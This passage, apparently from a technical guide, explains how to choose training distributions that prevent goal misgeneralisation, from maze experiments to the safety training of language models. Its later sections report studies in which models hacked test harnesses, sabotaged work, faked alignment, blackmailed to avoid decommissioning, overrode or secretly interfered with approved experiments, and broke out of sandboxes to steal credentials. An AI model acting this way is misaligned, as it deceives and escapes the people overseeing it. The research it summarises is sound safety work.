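The proof builds this policy one level at a time. On each non-distinguishing level, the policy does whatever is best for the proxy goal, which by definition is also best for the intended goal, so it loses nothing. On each distinguishing level, it follows a proxy-optimal policy that loses more than C, which exists by definition. A single policy can combine these behaviours because it can observe which level it is in. In training, it loses at most 1 on a share α of levels, so its average loss is at most α, which is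 within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of levels.

Suppose 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, the policy loses more than 0.8 on each distinguishing level, and the tolerance is 0.02. The policy's average loss in training is at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance, but its average loss in deployment is more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

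This loss is relative to the best possible return, so it doesn't show whether the policy does harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that theorists should also compare an agent's performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. By that standard, a mouse sitting in an empty corner is useless but harmless, while the agent that followed the "anti-expert" from one wrong sphere to the next did worse than no agent.

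### What minimax regret guarantees

The second theorem replaces average return with the largest expected regret that a level chooser can produce.

**Theorem 2.** If a policy π satisfies

max_Λ G(π; Λ) ≤ min_{π′} max_Λ G(π′; Λ) + ε

then V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max_{π′} V(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε.

A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum loses at most ε in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there.

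The proof again assumes that the policy can observe the level. A single policy can then achieve zero regret on every level, so the minimum in the first inequality is zero. The policy π therefore has a regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels, including the deployment distribution, where regret is the shortfall in average return. With a tolerance of 0.02, the policy in the example loses at most 0.02 in deployment instead of more than 0.72. The theorem holds even if the designer does not know what the proxy goal is.

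The same symbol stands for very different tolerances in the two theorems. An average loss of 0.02 allows complete failure on 2% of levels, while a worst-case loss of 0.02 means that no level has a loss above 0.02. Much of the protection therefore comes from assuming that training can meet the stricter standard.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also allow for an imperfect level chooser. If the chooser always finds levels whose regret is within η of the maximum, the limit on the deployment loss becomes ε + η. An η of 0.1, for example, raises the limit from 0.02 to 0.12. But if the chooser never finds a distinguishing level, η is at least 0.8 for the policy in the example, and the guarantee is almost useless.

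### Three maze tasks

The researchers tested the theory in three tasks on a 13 by 13 grid. In the third, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that plain domain randomisation needed to avoid goal misgeneralisation.

| Task | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal | Share needed |
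|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese placed at random | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10% |

The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also included training without any such levels and training only on them. Each policy was then tested on 256 distinguishing levels. The policies that failed these tests still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in the distinguishing ones, so they were still competent but were pursuing the wrong goal.

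The published settings imply that randomisation drew about 1.56 million mazes in each of the cheese tasks. At a share of 1%, about 15,600 of these were distinguishing, but the mouse in the corner task still learned to ignore the cheese. Thousands of different distinguishing mazes can be too few if they make up a small enough part of training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared randomisation with two methods that select levels by regret: robust prioritised level replay, which replays high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. Both methods estimated regret as the best return on a level minus the policy's current average return there. One version of the estimate used a search algorithm to calculate the best return exactly. The other used the highest return the policy had ever achieved on that level, which designers could also do in environments where exact calculation is impractical.

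In the corner task, every regret-based method generalised correctly when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the generator's output, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero. At a share of 1 in 100,000, the generator would have supplied only about 16 distinguishing levels in a whole run of either cheese task, but ACCEL could multiply them by making edited copies. Prioritised replay with the practical regret estimate was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods.

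These methods took nearly twice as long to run because they also have to play levels to score them. But the extra time does not explain their advantage. In the dish task, randomisation gradually overcame the problem with longer training when the share was 0.1%. At lower shares, even with 7.5 times the usual training, it still did worse than most regret-based methods had done in the usual time.

Choosing the levels with the lowest return did not work as a replacement for choosing those with the highest regret. In the corner task, for most training distributions, about 80% of the levels this method kept were impossible, compared with about 18% of the generator's ordinary levels. The resulting policies performed badly even on ordinary levels.

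### Why ACCEL failed in the keys task

ACCEL did worse than plain randomisation in the keys task when it used the practical estimate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the estimate, because chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels. A policy is therefore unlikely to achieve a high return there by chance, so the estimate doesn't capture how much better the policy could do.

For example, using made-up numbers and no discounting, suppose the mouse wastes its time on keys in a level with ten keys and three chests. It opens 0.9 chests on average and has never opened more than one, so its estimated regret is 0.1, although its true regret is 2.1. On a level with three keys and ten chests, it opens two chests on average and has once opened three, so its estimated and true regret are both 1. The chooser therefore prioritises the second level, even though the mouse has more to learn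 from the first.

Editing probably makes this worse, because ACCEL fills its buffer with variations on levels that already have misleading scores. Calculating regret exactly removed the problem, which is good evidence that the estimate caused it, not the aim of minimising regret.

### Why the thresholds vary

The 10% and 1% thresholds are not general rules. In the dish task, the policy's input marked the dish in six layers and the cheese in only one, which made the dish easier to learn about. With the dish marked in one layer, even randomisation was fairly robust when only a small share of training situations separated the goal from the proxy. Adding layers made randomisation more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

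CoinRun needed a smaller share than the corner task, but we can't tell why, because the games, networks and training runs also differed. Designers have to measure the threshold for their own system. A share of 10% is a reasonable starting point, since it was enough in all three maze tasks.

### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee depends on the reward being reliable in the distinguishing levels. If the reward is wrong there, selection by regret can make matters worse. Suppose a programming error rewards the mouse for touching a wall whenever the cheese is away from the corner. A mouse that goes straight to the cheese then has high regret under the faulty reward, so the chooser will train it on these levels until it learns to touch walls.

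When a trained model misbehaves, it can be hard to tell whether the reward was wrong. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which still gave advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Perhaps it had seen few harmful requests in training and learned to be informative in every case, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. Adding harmful requests to the training would help if the first explanation is right, but would strengthen the behaviour if the second is.

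The policy must also be able to tell levels apart. If it can't, some regret may be unavoidable, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the limit on the deployment loss becomes ε + g, where

g = (lowest achievable worst-case regret) − (lowest achievable regret in deployment)

In the earlier T-shaped maze with a hidden goal, the best strategy is to guess, which gives a regret of 1. If the policy will be used only in ordinary mazes, where zero regret is possible, then g = 1 and the limit is too loose to be useful. Beukman and colleagues' method addresses this problem by setting aside levels whose regret can fall no further and continuing to train on the rest.

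### When training contains no distinguishing levels

When the original generator supplied no distinguishing levels, even ACCEL with exact regret failed to prevent goal misgeneralisation, because its edits moved walls and starting positions but never the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits to move the cheese as well, ACCEL produced its own distinguishing levels and could prevent goal misgeneralisation. The designer still had to make the cheese's position editable, though not necessarily knowing that it mattered.

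If neither the generator nor the edits can produce such levels, better optimisation does not help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related lemma for two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training situation but conflict elsewhere. If training may produce any capable agent that is optimal for the intended goal in the training situations, it may produce one that pursues the other goal. Unlike Theorem 1, the lemma does not rely on a tolerance for error, so it applies even to perfect training.

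Many features never vary in training, and designers may not think of them as features. In a hypothetical example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to schedule a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always meets friends in restaurants. It might learn to book restaurants rather than to follow her preferences. To prevent this, its designers would have had to include a training situation in which she preferred video calls.

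### Asking an expert

Another approach is to let the agent ask for help when it meets an unfamiliar situation. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and an "expert" with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin placed randomly and could ask the expert to choose its next action.

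In the first set of tests, the agent asked for help whenever it was unsure what to do, for instance when its most likely action had a low probability. All five measures of uncertainty led to better results than never asking. But most requests came at the far right wall, after the agent had passed the coin.

The researchers then used an anomaly detector, which compared what the agent was seeing with what it had seen in training. This worked better, especially when the detector used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. But asking at random, equally often, clearly beat the uncertainty measures and did about as well as the best detector, probably because some random requests come before the agent has missed the coin.

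To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained a separate network on the test levels to decide when to ask. When given the image, this network asked 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never without it. When given only the agent's internal features, it asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. The researchers conclude that these features probably do not represent the coin at all.

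There is some evidence against this. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than the invisible-coin baseline predicted, so the coin may have had some influence on them. But *CoinRun* suggests that avoiding monsters and lava could explain a small advantage in getting the coin. Either way, an agent trained without levels that separate the goal from the proxy may lack the information to recognise one, and its uncertainty is then a poor guide to when it should ask for help. A designer should compare any rule for asking with random requests and account for the expert's time, which these tests left out.

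Shah and colleagues also mention training several policies and asking a person when the policies disagree. Requiring the policies to be unanimous could lead to too many requests, and the method would miss the problem if all of them had learned the same proxy goal.

### Predicting which proxy an agent will learn

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxy goals that are simpler than the intended goal, that suit the network's inductive biases, or that the agent achieves more often. Collecting keys is an example of the last kind, since the mouse needs a key to open a chest.

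*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied such biases more systematically. In it, 108 agents were trained to reach objects of a given colour and shape in a maze, some in one stage and others in two stages with different goals. Each agent then chose between pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. A single score per object for each agent predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to set the scores.

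Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Designers therefore can't assume that agents will always favour the same kind of feature, and should test the network they intend to use.

Brown and Young also propose a way to predict these preferences from the training history. Let φ be the list of features of the training goal and φ′ that of another object. In the simplest case, with no earlier training, the value that the agent gives the other object is

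v(φ′) = v(φ) × (φ′ᵀ S Sᵀ φ) / (φᵀ S Sᵀ φ)

The researchers fit the matrix S to data from many agents. It represents how strongly training on one feature affects the value of each feature. Suppose shape has a weight of 3 in S Sᵀ and colour a weight of 1, with no effects between features. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has three quarters of the red cross's value and a red ring has one quarter, so the agent usually prefers the blue cross.

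A model fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. This is an early result from one type of network, with one run per training history. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well.

Agents often kept their first-stage goals after the second stage. In the runs that showed this, the second stage contained only the new goal object, so pursuing the old one never reduced the agent's return. By the equal-return argument, the reward therefore did not select against the old goal. A designer who wants to correct a proxy goal with further training should put the proxy and the intended goal in the same levels, far enough apart that the agent has to choose between them.

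### A procedure for finding candidate proxies

A designer can look for proxy goals before deployment by listing the features that always accompany success and then breaking each link:

1. **Collect successful episodes and list what they have in common.** Include the position, colour and surroundings of the goal, the route, the number of objects, the length of the episode and the behaviour of other agents. Add intermediate steps, such as collecting keys, and conditions that never changed.
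2. **Put the likeliest proxies first.** These are features that are easy to detect, or that the agent encounters more often than the reward itself.
3. **Build levels that break each link.** Move the goal away from its usual place, for example, and leave something else there. Check by hand that the reward is correct in these levels.
4. **Run the current policy on them.** Record where it goes as well as its return, and compare its success rate with that of a policy that cannot see the goal.
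5. **Add the levels that expose a proxy to training.** Start with a share of around 10%, or let a regret-based method choose among them if it has a good estimate of regret. Then repeat the test.

Langosco and colleagues used the third step to test whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. When they made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. However, the network that predicted the agent's future reward gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. The policy and the reward-predicting network had learned different proxies from the same training, so a designer who inspected only the predictions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the agent's behaviour.

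A readable policy can make the first step easier. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent with a decision-tree policy in a grid where the goal and a patch of lava never moved. The tree showed that the policy had not learned the general task, and the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. Getting stuck is closer to a loss of competence than to pursuit of the wrong goal, but the missing variation was already visible in the tree before the test.

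Small variations may not completely break the link between the intended goal and a proxy. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the usual corner. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Breaking one correlation at a time is useful for diagnosis, but in training it can leave a proxy that still earns full reward. Suppose the cheese is usually yellow, in the corner and next to a lamp. If each new level changes only one of these features, a mouse that goes wherever most of them point will still find the cheese every time. Some training levels should therefore break several correlations at once, including some in which all the usual clues point to the wrong place.

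## Choosing scenarios for the safety training of language models

Developers usually give a language model safety training before releasing it. They take a set of prompts, such as requests for help with a crime, and either reward the model for good responses or train it to imitate examples of them. These prompts cover only a small part of the situations the model will encounter in use, so its behaviour in the rest depends on how it generalises.

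Suppose one policy refuses to help with theft in every setting, while another refuses in conversation but makes a fraudulent payment when it has access to a banking tool. If every safety prompt is a conversation without tools, the two policies behave identically in training, so no reward can favour one over the other. To distinguish them, the developer has to add prompts in which the model has tools.

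Some of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning and some from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a fixed set of example responses. Fine-tuning experiments are quicker, but their results do not always hold for reinforcement learning.

### Refusing in words but not in actions

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that refusals in chat often did not carry over to tool calls. In the worst cases, models made the unsafe call on 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal associated with refusing was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Artificially restoring that signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so the weaker signal is at most part of the explanation.

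An agent can also cause harm while carrying out a legitimate request. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used 144 tasks of this kind, each with several steps and simulated tools. Four safety-trained models all scored poorly. The researchers then trained them for safety on agentic tasks, and afterwards for helpfulness. About 84% of the safety gains remained after the helpfulness training. The models therefore probably scored poorly at first because their original safety training had not covered such tasks, rather than because later helpfulness training had undone it.

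### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

Gaps in safety training matter more if the model has picked up bad habits elsewhere. One source of bad habits is reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied its effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that came from Anthropic's real training runs and had tests a program could pass without solving the problem. For example, the program could exit early with the code that signals success, or return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. The models had already learned about these hacks from their prompts or from synthetic documents.

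The models that learned to hack also misbehaved in ways that the coding tasks had never rewarded. They sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning on chat prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that misalignment then fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

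The UK government's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the effect with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The researchers trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems that had the same three loopholes. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them in most runs. When only synthetic documents described the hacks, two of the four learned to use them.

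Misconduct beyond hacking was much less consistent. The four runs that learned to hack from documents had average misalignment rates between 5.7% and 12.8%, and most of the increase came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where rates ranged from 15% to 65%. In two models, training on the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, so hacking can't explain all of the increase. The institute also used a stricter grader than the original study, so the two sets of rates are hard to compare.

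In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, by reinforcement learning on a varied set of hackable coding tasks and let them discover the hacks. GPT-OSS learned to replace the test-running program with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated in some unfamiliar environments. But they scored about zero on the six tests from the original study, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitoring system, as it had before the training.

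Yudelson and Ivanov consider several explanations, but their experiments do not show which is correct. These models might resist emergent misalignment, but both developed it after supervised fine-tuning. The synthetic documents might teach a model to associate hacking with a malicious character, yet the original study also found misalignment when prompts rather than documents described the hacks. A wide variety of hacks might teach a set of separate tricks instead of a general disposition to cheat. Or the training may have been too weak.

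A later Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, suggests that the choice of test also matters. Researchers trained a large Claude model by reinforcement learning on 80 production environments with known loopholes. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its sandbox and stole credentials to get an answer key. In tests without a visible grader or a reward for misbehaving, it appeared aligned. Yudelson and Ivanov's models showed a milder version of this pattern. They sought reward more than before where the scoring was obvious and behaved normally elsewhere.

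### Removing the loophole or permitting its use

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable (inoculation prompting).

Preventing the reward hacking removes the cause. The Claude model in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* never carried out unauthorised attacks before its training on hackable tasks. Anthropic later simulated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to hack rewards attacked the platform in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. But it is hard to find every loophole in a large and changing collection of tasks, especially as models get better at spotting them.

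Inoculation prompting changes the task prompt but leaves the loophole and the reward in place. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested it with supervised fine-tuning in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). To stop a model from learning to write code that works only on the given test cases, they added a request for such code to the training prompts, then left it out after training. In four settings, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the intended skills.

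The method works on the condition under which the model learns the behaviour. Ordinary training on a hackable task x raises the first of these probabilities, and inoculated training raises the second:

π(hack | x)

π(hack | x, hacking is allowed)

In the second case, the prompt permits the hack, so the training does not also teach the model to break rules. The developer then deploys the model without that permission and relies on the higher probability of hacking not carrying over. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that worked best were those that drew out the behaviour most strongly before training.

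MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% by using inoculation with reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from six versions of the system prompt on one 7-billion-parameter model, though that model had shown little misalignment to begin with.

The main weakness is that the behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training context. In another 2025 paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train models on insecure code with a system prompt describing a malicious assistant. The models behaved well without a system prompt, but the misconduct returned when prompts called the model evil and, to some degree, when a prompt told it that it writes secure code.

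Dubiński and colleagues found similar hidden triggers after two other common remedies: mixing harmful examples with ordinary ones, and training on ordinary examples after the harmful ones. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions, with and without a cue from the training data. All the results come from supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | No cue | With a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
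| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Near zero | 0.41% | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% | The answer is for a class |

The 10,000 later examples left very little misconduct even with the cue, so some remedies hide much more misconduct than others. Inoculation may have done well in the original reinforcement-learning experiment because the models trained on their own attempts and reasoned before answering. In the supervised experiments, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time after training on another model's responses, but 11.6% of the time after training on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the training examples cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.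 Training on examples with the reasoning removed still lowered it to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself accounts for only part of the drop.

Developers may be able to predict which prompts will bring back a suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared a model's internal activity under different prompts with its activity under the inoculation prompt. More of the suppressed behaviour returned when the two were more similar, and this similarity was a better predictor than similarity between the prompts' texts.

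Inoculation is therefore an easy safeguard against loopholes that the developer has missed, but having it is a poor reason to leave known ones open. Neither inoculation nor prevention helps with misconduct that has another cause, such as a model's expectations about how an AI in a difficult position would act. More varied safety training might help with that kind of misconduct.

### A gap in Claude's safety training

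In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent with access to a company's email learns that it is about to be decommissioned and that the man carrying this out is having an affair. Claude 4 models, among others, sometimes blackmailed him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes. The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour, training for other abilities might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned from pretraining.

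The researchers concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. When they changed the AI's name in one scenario from Claude to something else, the model misbehaved more, as if the safety training applied only to a character called Claude. Alignment also improved during reinforcement learning, which they took as evidence against the first two explanations. But that run used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it is a weak test of whether training for other abilities contributed.

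To close the gap, they first generated thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did nothing unethical, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new responses with a system prompt that encouraged openness and careful thought about ethics, and removed the prompt before training. In these responses the model made the same decisions but was more likely to discuss its values and explain its choice.

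The table shows average misalignment on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. All the training was supervised.

| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good decisions | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good decisions with reasons | About 29 million | About 3% |
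| The same, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last dataset, which looks nothing like the tests, a person describes a problem and the model gives advice without taking any action. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to affect more of the network before a human approves. The model declines to pick a threshold, explains why the people who run the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval. This dataset matched the effect of the large dataset that resembled the tests, with 1/28 of the text.

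The quality of the responses mattered more than the subject. Before training, Claude rewrote every response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should think and behave. Without that step, misalignment was 19%, barely below the starting level.

### The risk of training on the test scenarios

Kutasov and colleagues consider it reasonable to train on the scenario that exposed a failure if the fault is narrow, such as one known trick for getting round a model's safeguards. They argue that blackmail is a symptom of something broader. Training on similar scenarios can remove the symptom, and with it the developer's means of detecting the underlying problem.

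Training a model on scenarios that resemble a test can improve its test result without making it behave well elsewhere. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Among the experimental models, one trained on 3 million tokens of advice also did better on a broad automated assessment than both models trained on test-like scenarios, one of which used 85 million tokens.

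Progress on the original tests has not eliminated agentic misconduct. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in later models. In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. None of the Claude models hid their interference, but Claude Opus 4.6 openly overrode the team in 13 of 20 runs. The researchers had adjusted the scenario until it produced failures, so these rates are little evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. They do indicate how far a new dilemma can be from those covered in training.

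### Tools the model never needs

Kutasov and colleagues also tested coverage with reinforcement learning. They started from chat environments in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to talk the model out of its safeguards. In some, they added tool descriptions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, but left the user's message unchanged. The tools were of no use for the request, and a human was always present in the conversation, so the new versions were still quite unlike the blackmail tests.

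Mixing them in made the model improve faster on those tests, a gain that Kutasov and colleagues call small but significant. Liu and colleagues got a similar benefit from adding irrelevant text to the environments of language-model agents. The mere presence of tools during training may stop a model from treating their absence as a sign that its safety training applies. But the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

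Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises provides more direct evidence on agentic environments. Anthropic looked for causes in the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. That model had repeatedly explained away evidence that its surroundings were real.

Some training environments had faults that made the intended solution impossible. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model responded with reckless or dishonest acts, such as guessing many passwords, and justified them by saying that the environment was simulated. It was right, since many training environments are simulations. Anthropic suspects that training in simulations inclines its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. The behaviour became rarer during training, and the company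 did not identify a single root cause.

Anthropic had also built environments to teach the opposite lesson. Each was an ordinary task with a legitimate obstacle that made it impossible, and the model was rewarded only if it accepted failure without trying to get round the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these environments and one without. It released the version trained without them, partly because employees found it more usable and partly because the environments seemed to make the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

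In a follow-up experiment, two copies of the model continued training from the same point. Anthropic scored how badly each copy distorted the evidence in 12 scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The average score fell from about 5.2 at the starting point to 2.8 with more of these environments and to 4.1 in the released model. The released model's training had also included a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, which may account for some of the difference.

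### Coverage, reasons or a changed prior

Three things could explain why safety training generalises in these results. The training may cover more kinds of situation, give the model better reasons, or change the expectations about AI behaviour that the model learned in pretraining, often called its prior.

Coverage could explain the failures with tool calls and the improvement from the impossible tasks. It cannot be the whole explanation, because training on 30 million tokens of scenarios very similar to the tests reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%, while training on advice dialogues without any agentic dilemma nearly eliminated it.

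The best evidence that giving reasons helps is the further drop from 15% to 3%, since the scenarios were of the same kind and the decisions equally good. But the system prompt that produced the reasons probably also changed the tone and character of the responses. A cleaner comparison would keep the decisions and the length of the explanations fixed but replace the ethical reasons with practical ones.

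Kutasov and colleagues tested the third reading by training models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. This training, followed by supervised training on general conversations, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so the rate can't have fallen because the training covered the test situation. The improvement also persisted through reinforcement learning in the harmlessness environments.

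In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how robust such a change is. Their models assigned ships to trade routes in a fictional world. Some first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then went through supervised fine-tuning on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. The documents determined which motive the models mostly followed when the two later conflicted. The first group followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second maximised profit 92% of the time.

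The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the rate of maximising profit from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the model that had read about the charter still endorsed it about as often as before. A 2% share of revealing levels had also been enough to change what the CoinRun agents pursued.

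Descriptions alone were a weak substitute for examples. When fine-tuning included examples of only five of the charter's seven rules, descriptions of all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. In a different model that answered without reasoning first, the descriptions made a difference of 34% after supervised fine-tuning but only 8% after reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies.

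The two studies are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded the conduct their documents described, whereas training on the 164 examples rewarded the opposite. A better prior seems to help when training supports it or doesn't affect the same conduct, but a small amount of contrary training can undo it, and hackable coding tasks could provide that training.

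*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a sceptical essay from Redwood Research, mainly argues that most of the misconduct in current models comes from reinforcement learning that rewards apparent success on tasks that are hard to check. It also argues that inoculation and training on good character do not overcome this in practice. Kutasov and colleagues agree that their own methods cannot replace sound rewards, and do not expect those methods to stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it. A developer should therefore fix the tasks that reward misconduct before adding safety scenarios, or those tasks will reinforce behaviour that the scenarios are meant to prevent.

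## Testing whether the chosen distribution worked

A mouse that always runs to the corner earns full return on its training mazes, so its training score gives the designer no sign of a problem. The evidence has to come from levels that played no part in training, and from comparisons with policies that trained in other ways. A reasonable test has six steps:

1. Before training, set aside test levels that the training program cannot draw.
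2. Include levels inside the training range and levels outside it, and score them separately.
3. Start from a level that the policy handles well, and change one feature at a time until it fails.
4. Repeat the training with several random seeds, because two runs with the same settings can produce quite different policies.
5. Train simple alternatives at the same cost, including uniform randomisation and randomisation over easier levels.
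6. Report the score on the worst levels as well as the average.

Holding out levels takes more care when an algorithm chooses the training levels. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) allows such an algorithm to change how often it draws each training level, as long as it never draws one from outside the training set. A program that edits levels could recreate a held-out maze by accident, so holding out a whole region, such as every maze with the cheese in the bottom row, is safer than holding out a list of individual mazes. A designer who adjusts the training ranges after seeing the test results also needs fresh levels for the final test, because the old ones have influenced the training.

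### What each kind of test level can establish

Many generators offer no control except a random seed. The designer can train on one level, a small set of levels, or all levels except those from a few held-out seeds. Procgen's usual 200 training levels are a small set, and a policy that does well on them but badly on other seeds has probably memorised those levels.

Kirk and colleagues consider the test weak when training covers nearly all seeds, because it then does little more than rule out memorisation. They still recommend it as the standard for all reinforcement learning, where researchers used to test policies in the same environment they had trained them in. But this test would miss the mouse's problem. If the generator always puts the cheese in the corner, it does so for the held-out seeds too, and a policy that just goes to the corner gets a perfect score.

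A designer who controls individual features can choose more informative tests:

| Test levels | What a good score is evidence of | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The training levels | Training worked | Whether the policy memorised them |
| New seeds from the same generator | The policy did more than memorise | The effect of anything the generator never varies |
| New values inside the training range | The policy copes with values between those it met | New combinations |
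| Familiar values in new combinations | The policy can combine what it learned separately | Values outside the range |
| Values outside the training range | The policy extrapolates along that feature, at least that far | Larger changes and other features |
| A new kind of object | The policy copes with that object | Other new kinds |

A policy can fail the harder tests, lower in the table, even though its training distribution suits its intended use. The width of the training range matters too. Kirk and colleagues expect a policy trained with varying numbers of an object to handle a new number better than one trained with a fixed number. A score outside the training range therefore means little unless the designer also reports the range's width and how far outside it the test levels lay.

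Generators controlled only by a random seed do not allow most of these tests. To measure the effect of one feature, a researcher would have to label the generated levels or rewrite the generator to expose its settings. Kirk and colleagues prefer generators that let the researcher set the main features and fill in the details at random. Changing one feature at a time can miss failures that occur only when two features change together. Some tests should therefore combine features, since a robot might manage a slippery floor and a steep ramp but fail on a ramp that is both steep and slippery.

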